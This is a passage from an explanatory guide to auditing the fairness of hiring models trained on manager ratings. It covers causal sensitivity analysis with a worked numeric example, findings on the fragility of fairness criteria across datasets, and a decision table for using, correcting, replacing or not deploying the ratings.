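Some uncertainty about the ratings will remain after all these checks, so the company needs to know whether it matters. *The Fragility of Fairness* describes a way to calculate this, called causal sensitivity analysis. An analyst draws a diagram of what influences the recorded outcome, sets a limit on the error, such as 5% wrong labels, and adds any other assumptions that the evidence supports. A computer then finds the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the data and these assumptions. The analyst raises the limit until the range is too wide to be useful. The method needs only people's groups, recorded outcomes and model decisions, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing anyone's résumé.

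Suppose a company tests its model on 1,000 workers from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 100 workers are recorded as top performers. The model selects 60 of them and 90 of the other 900, so the measured true positive rate is 60% in both groups. Suppose also that A's labels are correct but up to 50 of B's are wrong.

| Assumption about B's wrong labels | Possible true positive rate for B |
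|---|---|
| They can be wrong in either direction | 20% to 100% |
| They are all top performers whom managers overlooked | 40% to 73% |
| The overlooked workers are also typical of B's top performers | 60% |

The lowest figure arises if 50 of the 60 selected top performers were mislabeled, which leaves 10 selected out of 50 real top performers. The true gap could therefore be 40 percentage points in either direction even when the company finds perfect equality. Even if managers' only error is to overlook top performers, ten overlooked workers whom the model rejects would lower B's rate to 54.5%. If the company tolerates a gap of no more than 5 points, errors in 1% of B's labels could overturn its finding. In the company in the worked example, managers wrongly left 6.8% of B workers off the list of top performers.

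The third assumption removes all the uncertainty, so it needs the strongest evidence. *The Fragility of Fairness* warns that unrealistic assumptions can make this kind of analysis dangerously misleading, and recommends starting with few assumptions before adding more. For instance, the company in the worked example would be wrong to assume that its overlooked workers are typical, because its managers mostly removed borderline top performers.

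Tests of the method covered 14 standard datasets, mainly about credit, crime and education, with three kinds of model and six fairness criteria. Small errors in the data were often enough to make a result meaningless. On Adult, an income dataset, if 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing, a model trained to satisfy equalised odds could have the largest violation mathematically possible. The most fragile criteria were those that require the people a model selects, or rejects, to have equally good outcomes in each group. Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, was the most robust because measuring it doesn't require labels. This makes it easy to check, though it isn't necessarily the right goal.

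These ranges describe the worst case, and the real error may be much less harmful. None of the datasets consists of managers' ratings, so the results don't show how fragile a typical hiring audit is. An employer can narrow the range with its own evidence, such as a names experiment that limits how much bias is plausible.

The correction should also not assume one error rate for everyone. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) returned to the health-care data and compared costs with chronic conditions for patients in and outside the care programme. Cost had substantially different error rates in the two groups. Because doctors had not enrolled patients at random, the programme may not have caused the difference. An employer could face the same problem if it fast-tracks some workers and their managers then see more of their work and rate it more accurately.

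### Choosing what to do with the ratings

In some cases the right decision is not to use a model. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give two warning signs: demographics influence nearly every piece of information, or earlier corrections failed because people changed their behaviour in response. The second would apply if managers lowered women's ratings to cancel an expected adjustment. A company that rejects the model would still need to check whether the people who choose applicants instead do so fairly.

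The table lists the evidence for each choice. A company may need to choose differently for different departments, or to use a set of ratings as an input after rejecting it as a target.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Use the ratings | Tests large enough to detect a harmful bias found little. Groups had comparable work. A and B workers with equal ratings did equally well on a later, separate measure. The largest bias the tests could have missed would not change the conclusion. |
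| Correct the ratings | The company knows which managers or which step caused the error, and its size within a useful margin. Shared workers, random assignment or an outside measure supports the estimate. Corrected ratings agree better with evidence that played no part in the correction. |
| Replace the ratings | Another measure covers the main parts of the job. The company collects it in the same way for everyone and has tested it for bias. If it combines several measures, at least one is beyond the manager's influence. |
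| Match distributions as a declared stopgap | Evidence suggests that the groups perform about equally and that the error is spread evenly over the applicants. The adjustment is lawful. The company keeps the original ratings, has begun a repair and has set a date to stop matching. |
| Do not deploy the model | A plausible error would reverse the conclusion, and no outside measure can narrow it. Or bias affects nearly all the available records, or managers have already worked around earlier corrections. |
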